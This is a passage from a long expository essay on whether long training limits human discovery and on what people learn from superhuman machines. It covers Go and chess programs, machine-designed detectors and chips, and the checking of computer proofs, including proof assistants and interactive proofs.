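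In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones studied 547 Nobel Prize winners and 286 great inventors. Their average age at the time of their great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Part of the increase came from an aging population, since a country with more 50-year-old scientists will have more discoveries by 50-year-olds. After adjusting for this among the Americans in his sample, Jones estimated that innovators became productive at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. Later innovators didn't make up for the late start by doing more in old age.

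According to Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011), about a fifth of Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine before 1905 did their prize-winning work before they were 30, but by 2000 hardly any did.

Jones used the world wars to test whether training was responsible, because they interrupted people's studies for reasons unrelated to science. Future laureates who were between their first and final degrees when either war broke out finished about two years later than others. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two or three years later, although Jones found little such delay after the First. It seems that even exceptional people could not skip their training.

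### What a late start costs

Suppose six more years of study delay the start of a scientist's career from age 25 to 31, and she retires at 65. She loses 6 of 40 working years, or 15 percent of her career. If people do their best work when they are young, she loses a larger share of her lifetime output. For example, if she could produce two units of work a year until she is 45 and one a year after that, a full career would produce 60 units. The six missing years would have produced 12 of them, or 20 percent. Jones estimates a 30 percent fall in what an innovator could achieve in a lifetime, because he found a delay of eight years and a steeper decline with age.

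A country can make up for this by employing more researchers. If each does 15 percent less, about 118 can do what 100 did before.

On these figures, a human life is still long enough. If the start of productive work kept moving by eight years a century, researchers would begin at about 39 in 2100 and 47 in 2200. That would be a soft limit, with each generation needing more years of training to make the same progress. The narrowing of expertise may become a problem sooner, since hiring more specialists doesn't broaden what any one of them knows.

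### Rising effort and its rival explanations

Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep progress going. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one contributes. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled at regular intervals for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2018). To keep income per person growing at the same rate, the country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years, which is a more than eightfold increase over a 40-year career.

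Whether ideas are harder to find depends on how one measures progress. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth, which treats going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 as the same achievement as going from one billion to two billion. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark. The second step adds a million times as many transistors, so if it took 18 times as many researchers, each of them added about 55,000 times as many transistors as a researcher on the first step. Measured by transistors added per researcher, research has become far more productive.

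Even if progress takes more effort, long training may not be the reason. People may have found the easiest ideas first, which economists call "fishing out". Jones acknowledges that fishing out would slow growth in much the same way as the burden of knowledge, and that both could be happening. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a forum post, suggests that ideas may also face growing barriers before they become products, or that scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money.

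The patent records give Jones some support, because a shortage of easy ideas would not by itself make inventors stay in one field. Jones also draws on the history of physics. The average age at which physicists made their great discoveries fell early in the twentieth century, reached its lowest point in the late 1920s, as they were completing quantum mechanics, and has risen since. Their age at the doctorate also fell and then rose. Jones thinks young physicists could reach the frontier quickly because the failure of the older theories left them less to learn. But quantum mechanics also gave physicists many new and fairly easy problems, so the fishing-out view would predict the same pattern. The early doctorates fit both explanations too, since an easy problem can make for a quick thesis.

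### Shorter paths and larger teams

Whichever explanation is right, physics shows that the path to the frontier can get shorter. Better notation can also shorten it. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electricity and magnetism in 20 equations. Twenty years later Oliver Heaviside rewrote its core as four equations, which students now learn.

New theories don't always let people forget the old ones. A reader of *Against the burden of knowledge* replied that engineers still study Newton's mechanics because it is an excellent approximation to Einstein's. The reader added that whoever builds a new theory has to master the current one to explain why the new one is better. Only students who come later can skip the old theory. Inventors are starting later and staying in narrower fields, which suggests that shortcuts have not kept up with the growth of knowledge, though something other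 than knowledge may be delaying them.

Learning is also hard to speed up when experts can't put what they know into words. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. His advantage came from recognizing arrangements he had seen before, and Simon later estimated that masters know tens of thousands of them. A good teacher can choose which positions a student sees, but the student still has to spend time studying them.

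People can divide the knowledge they need among a team, as the growing number of inventors per patent suggests. But in Jones's model, pooling knowledge only helps a team carry out an idea. The idea first has to occur to someone, and a person who knows more of the field is more likely to think of it because she has more knowledge to combine.

Specialization can greatly reduce the number of connections between fields that researchers are able to notice. Ten fields form 45 possible pairs. A researcher who knows three fields can notice connections within three pairs, so ten such researchers could cover up to 30 of the 45. If the burden of knowledge reduces each of them to two fields, they can cover at most ten pairs. Together they may still know all ten fields, but no one knows both fields in the other 35 or more pairs.

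Conversation can fill some of these gaps, but only if someone thinks to ask. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described how fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while another described the thick blood of people with Raynaud's disease, in which the fingers go cold and numb. Hardly anyone had read both. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. He had no medical training, so connecting two fields doesn't always require mastering both. It may take only a little reading in each, or a good way of searching. Connections are harder to find when nobody could recognize them without expert knowledge of both fields.

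### Years of study and amounts of data

People take years to train, but they learn from remarkably little data. American children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with Llama 3, a language model from Meta that learned from as many as 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A child learns to speak from about a hundred-thousandth as much language as Llama 3 did.

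This comparison slightly overstates how well the child does, because Llama 3 learned dozens of languages and a great deal of computer code from its text, and a 13-year-old hasn't learned law or chemistry. A person would take far too long to read widely enough to learn all that. Reading four hours a day at 250 words a minute for thirty years would cover about 660 million words, a tiny fraction of the model's training text.

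Since 2023, researchers have tried to close the gap through a yearly competition, the BabyLM Challenge. Teams train language models on at most 100 million words, including children's stories, film subtitles and transcribed conversation. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report on the first year in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. One test gave the models pairs of sentences like "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" and checked whether they assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. The best model scored about 3 percent below people. The overall winner beat Llama 2, which had trained on 20,000 times as much text, by 0.74 to 0.71.

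Most of the winner's lead over Llama 2 came from a test of which patterns a model prefers when its examples are ambiguous. Llama 2 did better on language understanding, 0.84 to 0.78, although the organizers gave the small models extra training on those tasks and gave Llama 2 only a few examples. The winner had also gone through its training text more than 450 times, and no child hears every sentence that often. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that networks can learn a lot about grammar from the amount of text a person encounters, but not yet in a way that resembles how people learn.

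The organizers have since limited teams to about ten passes through the text. The most popular approach has been to present easy material before hard material, as schools do, but Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that changes to the network's design or to its training task worked better. Giving models other advantages children have didn't help much either. According to Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, no model that also learned from pictures beat the organizers' own models, and none that learned from another model's feedback beat the best text-only entries. Today's networks may make poor use of pictures and feedback, so these results don't show that sight and conversation are useless to children.

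Children may also use more computation per word. Carlsmith's central estimate implies that a brain performs about 4 × 10²³ operations in its first 13 years. By a standard rule of thumb, training one of the organizers' 120-million-parameter models takes about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 400,000 times fewer. A child uses most of her operations for seeing, moving and other activities, but she could still use far more on each sentence than the model does.

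Learning from little data matters for discovery because new subjects have little data. Doctors may have seen only 40 patients with a new disease, and there won't be a trillion words about it to train a network on. But large models can also pick up a new task from a few examples after long initial training. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words don't reliably develop this ability, and earlier work they cite suggests that it takes billions. So the long initial training may be what lets a large model learn quickly later. A developer also has to train the model only once and can then copy it, while every new chemist has to start learning from scratch.

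### Testing specialists against a generalist

The best evidence that short lives restrict discovery would be many confirmed findings that depend on combining fields no single person has mastered. A few wouldn't be enough, since Swanson made his findings by reading outside his own field.

Researchers could run a more controlled test with machines, because they can choose what a machine knows. They could train one model on chemistry, medicine and geology, and train three others of the same design on one of those subjects each. The three specialists could exchange unlimited messages, and as a group they would get the same problems and the same total computing time as the generalist. If the specialists found as much as the generalist, then dividing up knowledge would do little to hinder discovery, at least for minds that communicate well. If the generalist kept finding connections that the specialists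 missed, that would support Jones's claim that some ideas come only to a mind that knows several fields. If neither found much, the easy ideas may already have been found.

Researchers could then show the generalist's discoveries to human specialists and measure how long the specialists took to understand them. If a chemist needed only a month of reading in geology to understand a discovery, all she had lacked was a reason to do that reading. If each discovery took her another ten years of training, she could understand only a few before she retired.

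## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

When a machine outperforms people at a task, they may be able to learn what it found, or only use its results without understanding them. Deutsch expects that people can understand anything a machine finds, while Yampolskiy expects some of it to be beyond human understanding. Go and chess offer the best evidence so far, because programs have beaten the best players for years and professionals have strong reasons to learn how.

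### Self-play and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, then had it improve by playing against itself.

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol became famous because hardly anyone would have played it. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program estimated the chance of a human player choosing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players had long thought that such a move gave away too much territory along the side, and some commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. But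 professionals could soon explain it as a trade of territory at the edge for influence over the center.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It started with a neural network that made random guesses. For each position, the network gave every move a probability and estimated who would win. A search program used these to look ahead through sequences of moves, so it usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to bring its guesses closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the games' final results. Better guesses improved the next search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

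In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, lost 3–0 to an improved AlphaGo and concluded that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" about the game. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* notes that AlphaGo Zero beat that same version 89–11 a few months later.

### How professional Go changed

Ke Jie was exaggerating. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking up to 60 from each game. About 40 percent matched the moves that KataGo, a freely available superhuman program, would have chosen.

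Shin and colleagues scored the other moves by comparing KataGo's estimates of a player's chance of winning after the best move and after the move she made. If the best move would give her a 55 percent chance and her move gives her 52 percent, she loses three points and scores 97. By this measure, professional play hardly improved from 1950 to 2016, then improved sharply once superhuman programs appeared.

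Go players also became more adventurous. Nearly every game eventually reaches a sequence of moves that nobody has played before, and after 2016 this happened earlier in the game. The new moves also got better. Before 2016, the first move to depart from all earlier games scored about 0.6 points below other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, and the gap then shrank to about 0.1 points.

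Memorizing the programs' moves doesn't explain the players' improvement very well. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99 percent of games no longer matched any earlier game that players could have memorized. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, which would have interrupted any memorized sequence.

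The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes another study by Shin's group, which compared professionals who had access to a program with players in the Korean Army, who had none. Only the professionals with access improved significantly. *Computers and chess masters* also summarizes *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* by Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), who found a gain that reached about two percentage points within two years and then leveled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

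*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a smaller effect. Beheim studied 118,348 games that people played against each other between 1600 and 2024, and concluded that AI had disrupted the choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly. The two results are compatible because Beheim looked at the first two moves of each game, where players have few sensible options. Most of what professionals learned from the programs must concern later moves.

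A player could learn to make better moves without understanding why they work. But choosing well in positions nobody has seen before comes close to recognizing what a theory implies without calculating. Professionals still lose to the programs, so they have learned only part of what makes the programs strong. Some of the rest is calculation that no person could learn to do.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

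Go professionals chose for themselves what to learn from the programs, and may have missed whatever was hardest to see. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that people didn't have. They then tried to teach those ideas to people.

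They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help someone solve a task. Inside AlphaZero's network, each chess position produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, which they can write as a list of weights. To find one, they take a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that its search rejected. They then look for a list v that satisfies

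v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ holds the activations for the preferred sequence, z⁻ holds those for the rejected one, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If the activations are (2, 5, 1) for the preferred sequence and (2, 1, 4) for the other, a weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the rest satisfies the condition, because 5 is greater than 1. If a plan works by preventing something, they reverse the inequality. They keep the weights as small as possible, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves out irrelevant information.

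This produces far too many candidates, some of which apply only to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the full version on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The student learned faster from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

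They also wanted concepts that were new to people. For each one, they tried to rebuild its list of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and they kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate result. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first test, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both.

One of the surviving concepts involves unusual ways of exploiting a weakness. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved it farther forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn near the king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In the continuation that AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen, usually counted as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, which total 6. The trade works because the pawn's advance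 has exposed Black's king. White would be losing if the pawn had stayed where it was.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

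| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and worse on two. If studying had made no difference and each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but about four puzzles per concept before and after are too few to tell which concepts the grandmasters learned.

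The study also had no comparison group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the grandmasters only to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, though they think players this experienced already look for such moves. They could test this by giving each grandmaster some final puzzles on concepts he had not studied. If he improved just as much on those, he would have learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style.

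Schut and colleagues also chose concepts that were likely to be teachable. They tested this with a network as the student, which excludes concepts that don't carry over from one example to another but doesn't guarantee that people can learn the rest. They also searched only for concepts that fit a single direction in the network. The study therefore shows that people can probably learn some machine knowledge, but it doesn't show how much.

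The grandmasters learned from examples, much as Simon's chess masters learned to recognize positions. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions of the concepts may miss much of what matters, and suggest that a truly new concept might need a new word. A player could use such a concept well but be able to explain it to a student only by showing the same puzzles.

### What superhuman programs get wrong

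A program can beat people at a game without having learned everything they know about it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to exploit the mistakes of the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs can beat it.

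In its most effective attack, the program lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps rating its chances of winning highly until it is too late to save the stones. An ordinary club player would see the danger much sooner. Human experts learned the attack and beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. It also worked against other superhuman programs, and training KataGo to defend against it didn't remove the weakness.

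Self-play probably produced few games with such rings, so training had little chance to correct the mistake. A scientific model could likewise predict better than any person on familiar cases but fail badly on an unusual one. People would need to know enough about the subject to notice, just as Go players could recognize KataGo's blunder because they had learned the game themselves. Heidari and Mohseni warn that a scientific community could keep accumulating impressive knowledge while gradually losing the ability to understand or challenge it, because understanding lasts only if people pass it on.

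### Designs without a designer's reasons

Engineers also use machines to search for designs, and some of the results look as strange to them as move 37 did to Go players. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a physics journal in 2025), the physicist Mario Krenn and two collaborators used a program to design gravitational-wave detectors, which split laser light between long arms and compare it when it returns.

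A part is either in a design or not, which makes it hard for a program to improve the design gradually. To make gradual changes possible, the physicists started with a large grid that had room for far more lasers and mirrors than a detector needs, and let the program adjust the settings of each one. The program could then, in effect, remove a mirror by turning its reflectivity down to zero. In simulations, the search found 50 designs that outperformed the human design the physicists compared them with.

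A raw design of this kind can be a tangle of parts, many of which do nothing useful. The physicists removed parts and checked in the simulation whether the detector still worked as well. Once only the essential parts remained, they could work out what each one did and connect it with known physics. One design added a three-kilometer ring in which the light circulated before it reached the sensor. After months of work, the physicists recognized it as a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had proposed decades earlier but nobody had built.

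They also found ideas that nobody had explored before, and published all 50 designs for others to study. Anyone who wondered what a part was for could remove it in the simulator and see what changed, because the simulator contained only physics that people already understood. But if a machine discovered an unknown law of nature, people would not already have a simulator that included that law.

Engineers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras designed wireless communication chips that are still hard to explain. They treated part of each chip as a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 16 × 16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷. A neural network predicted how each pattern would carry and radiate signals, and a search program kept the best patterns and varied them. The engineers built a handful of the designs, and they worked.

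Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that AI designed the chips in hours, compared with weeks for a human designer. The chips' shapes look random. Lead researcher Kaushik Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

But the engineers understand both how the search works and the electromagnetism that makes the chips work. They can't explain why one pattern is better than another in a way that would let them draw the next chip by hand. Somebody might still find such an explanation, perhaps by pruning as the physicists did. It's also possible that a pattern has no shorter explanation than the full calculation of how signals move through it. In that case the program would have no deeper explanation either, since it tried many patterns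 and kept the ones that scored well. The chips would be useful objects that nobody understands beyond that calculation, which is different from a machine understanding something that people can't.

Chip companies may never find out why a chip designed by a program works. If the program can design the next chip in an afternoon, they have little reason to pay an engineer to spend months studying the last one.

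### Three roles for a machine

In their 2022 paper on AI and understanding, Krenn and colleagues describe three ways that machines can contribute to understanding. A machine can act as a microscope, showing scientists something they couldn't observe directly, such as how the atoms in a protein move in a simulation. It can be a source of inspiration, producing a surprising result that people then learn to explain. Or it can be what they call an agent of understanding, a machine that itself understands.

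AlphaGo and the detector program were sources of inspiration, because people worked out the reasons for themselves. AlphaZero comes slightly closer to the third role, but Schut and colleagues did most of the teaching. They found the concepts, discarded the poor ones and chose the puzzles.

According to *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023), Krenn and colleagues propose two conditions for a machine to understand something, one of which is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. This makes sense as a practical test, because a good explanation is strong evidence of understanding. But requiring it would settle the dispute by definition, since a machine could never count as understanding something that no person could learn. By the same rule, a physicist with only chimpanzees to teach wouldn't understand physics. *Speculative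 Exploration* also finds it unclear whether a machine has to understand something to help people understand it, and the detectors suggest that it doesn't.

### Whether self-taught machines escape human concepts

A machine that learns from people might inherit their ways of thinking, while one that teaches itself might develop ideas that no human shares. If so, the language models that companies now use in research would be easier to understand than a self-taught system, but less likely to find what people have missed. Beheim mentions the view that AI is mainly a social technology for accessing information that other people have accumulated, like a very sophisticated encyclopedia. He thinks this probably fits the 2016 version of AlphaGo but not later programs that learned without human games.

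But self-taught programs have more in common with people than this suggests. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero's network, although it never saw a human game. Many of these concepts appeared at around the same stage of training, when the program's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly. Researchers who replayed 300 years of human Go games found that professionals had been choosing the same moves as a self-taught program more and more often. The agreement rose steeply after 2017, when players could copy such a program, but it had been rising since long before then.

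People and programs probably converge because the same ideas win games for both. They seem to differ more in how they apply those ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to expect certain concepts in certain positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of its pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. People also have to beat opponents who get tired and run short of time, which is a different task from finding the best move.

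Convergence may be unusually likely in chess and Go because they have fixed rules and a clear winner. Two minds studying living cells might divide them into different parts and still make equally good predictions, just as physicists can write quantum mechanics in more than one way.

A machine that learns from people can still go beyond them. AlphaGo started from human games and still found move 37. Trial-and-error training may be moving language models in the same direction. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't favor reasoning that people can follow. The written reasoning of DeepSeek's 2025 model sometimes mixed languages and was hard to read. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made the reasoning clearer but slightly lowered the model's scores.

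### A concept that nobody can learn

The cases so far suggest that people can learn a good deal from machines that outperform them, at least when someone makes the effort to teach or explain. But researchers are more likely to report the ideas they managed to explain, so these successes can't show that every idea can be taught. A clear counterexample would be a useful concept that people failed to learn despite every attempt to teach it.

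Schut and colleagues' method could help to find one. Their grandmasters showed no improvement on five of the 13 concepts, which would be a good place to start. They had limited time and saw only a few examples of each concept, so other strong players could spend months on those five, with hundreds of puzzles. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. The players should be free to move the pieces and take notes, so that a poor memory for long sequences isn't mistaken for a failure to grasp the idea.

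Researchers would also have to show that there was something to learn. They could give the same puzzles to networks designed differently from AlphaZero and check whether those networks improved on new examples and won more games. If the networks failed too, the puzzles might be badly chosen, or the concept might be a quirk of AlphaZero. If the networks succeeded and the players still did no better on the concept than on ones they had never studied, Deutsch could reply that the players needed a better teacher, but he would have to explain why the networks had learned without one.

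## Machine proofs and the difference between checking and understanding

People often know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Engineers use theorems they have never seen proved, and mathematicians do the same outside their own specialties. But in those cases, somebody understands the proof. The dispute is whether people could be sure of a result that nobody can explain.

By late November 2026 this seemed to have happened. A mathematician working with an AI model had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 claim about prime numbers. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thinks the proof is extremely likely to be correct but says no human understands it yet.

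### Proofs too long to read

By the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries have different colors. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken listed well over a thousand map fragments and showed that any smallest map needing a fifth color would contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that no such map could contain any of them, so none exists. In the 1990s another team cut the list to 633 fragments but still needed a computer to check them.

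A proof from 2016 is much longer. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as in 3² + 4² = 5². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether it is possible to color every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one color. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 has to be blue. Then 12 and 13 can't both be blue, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple.

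They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The number 7,825 completes several triples, including one with 625 and 7,800 and another with 5,180 and 5,865. If the first pair is red and the second pair is blue, there is no color left for 7,825. The computer showed that every valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824 leads to a conflict of this kind.

There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to color the numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits. Heule and his colleagues used symmetries and forced choices to cut the search to just under a trillion cases. The full proof took up about 200 terabytes, or 100 billion pages at 2,000 characters a page. It gives no reason for 7,825 other than that every case fails, and there may be no better reason.

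In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued that the controversy over the four-color theorem reflected people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought mathematicians should judge their work by how much it helps people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this.

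Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistake. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but his papers were hard for outsiders to follow. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, even though it still had good problems. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining the background, and others joined in. His theorems about foliations were correct and he understood them, but that wasn't enough to keep other mathematicians in the field.

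### Why checking can be easier than finding

Anyone can check a proposed coloring of the numbers up to 7,824. There are about 9,500 triples in that range, so a person who checked one a minute would finish in about four weeks of full-time work. A computer would take less than a second. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the coloring. The claim that no coloring works for the numbers up to 7,825 is much harder to check, because no single example can show it.

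Proof assistants can check both kinds of claim. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. A mathematician might write that n² is even because n is even, but a proof assistant needs the missing steps: n = 2k for some whole number k, so n² = 2k × 2k = 2 × (2k²), which is even.

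In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of stacking spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a panel of twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99 percent sure of it. In 2003, Hales started a project to produce a formal proof that a machine could check, and he finished it in 2014.

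Most mathematicians who write formal proofs now use Lean. A large part of Lean expands shortcuts into elementary steps, and a small part, the kernel, checks each step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the statement in the code follows from Lean's axioms, the few assumptions it starts from. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written kernels in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

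AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. The Kepler proof took about 20 years of human work and was 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that copies of Claude had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks people learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and specialists already understood his proof.

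### Questioning a stronger prover

A proof assistant has to go through every step of a proof. In the 1980s computer scientists showed that a checker who can ask questions can sometimes do much less work.

Suppose a color-blind man doubts his wife's claim that two socks are different colors. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them to her again and asks whether he did. He repeats this 20 times. If the socks were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right all 20 times would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, he can be practically certain that the socks differ, though he still doesn't know what the difference looks like.

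A similar method works for enormous sums. Suppose a powerful computer, the prover, gives a checker what is supposed to be the sum of a formula's values for every combination of 0s and 1s. With 60 variables, there are about a billion billion combinations, far too many for the checker to add up herself. A formula with two variables can show how she checks the sum instead. For 3x + xy + 2, the four values are 2, 2, 5 and 6, so the total is 15. Suppose the prover gives 17.

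1. The checker asks for a formula in x alone that already includes both values of y. The correct one is 7x + 4, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 15. To match its claim, the prover has to give a wrong formula, such as 7x + 5, which gives 17.
2. She picks a random value for x, such as 10. The prover's formula gives 75, although the correct value is 74, and she asks it to justify the 75.
3. With x fixed at 10, the correct formula in y is 10y + 32, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 74. The prover needs 75, so it gives another wrong formula, such as 11y + 32.
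4. She picks a random value for y, such as 6. The prover's formula gives 98. She puts 10 and 6 into the original formula, gets 92 and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover avoids detection only if she happens to pick the value where its wrong line crosses the right one. This will almost never happen if she picks from a huge range. With 60 variables, she needs 60 rounds of questions and one calculation of her own.

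In 1990 Adi Shamir used this method, which Carsten Lund and others had developed, to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems that a checker with limited time can settle by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes longer than the age of the universe. Both include, for example, the question of who wins many board games on very large boards.

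The checker can therefore be almost certain of an answer she could never have worked out, but she doesn't learn why it is true. Some interactive proofs guarantee that she learns nothing except that the claim is true. But the theorem doesn't supply the prover, which may have to do an astronomical amount of work. It also applies only to questions that someone can state exactly.

### Checking the right statement

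A formal check has the same limitation. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code expresses the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

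An expert can see that mistake at a glance, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Around 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem.

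A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem passed the check even though the written proof was still wrong.

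### The results of 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI declared that Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test, a set of very hard problems with known answers, was saturated. But when Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 68 unsolved problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, the model solved two in a run with a fixed budget.

OpenAI spent much more on a single problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal model had found a case in which it does. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and puts the cost at $6–10 million.

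OpenAI also released a formal proof, so few mathematicians think the result is wrong, but some question whether it answers the right problem. The official prize problem lists several statements that would count as a solution. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI says it proved two of them, C and D. Both allow a smooth outside force to push on the fluid. Many mathematicians care more about the case without such a force, which the proof leaves open. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the outside force a controversial loophole.

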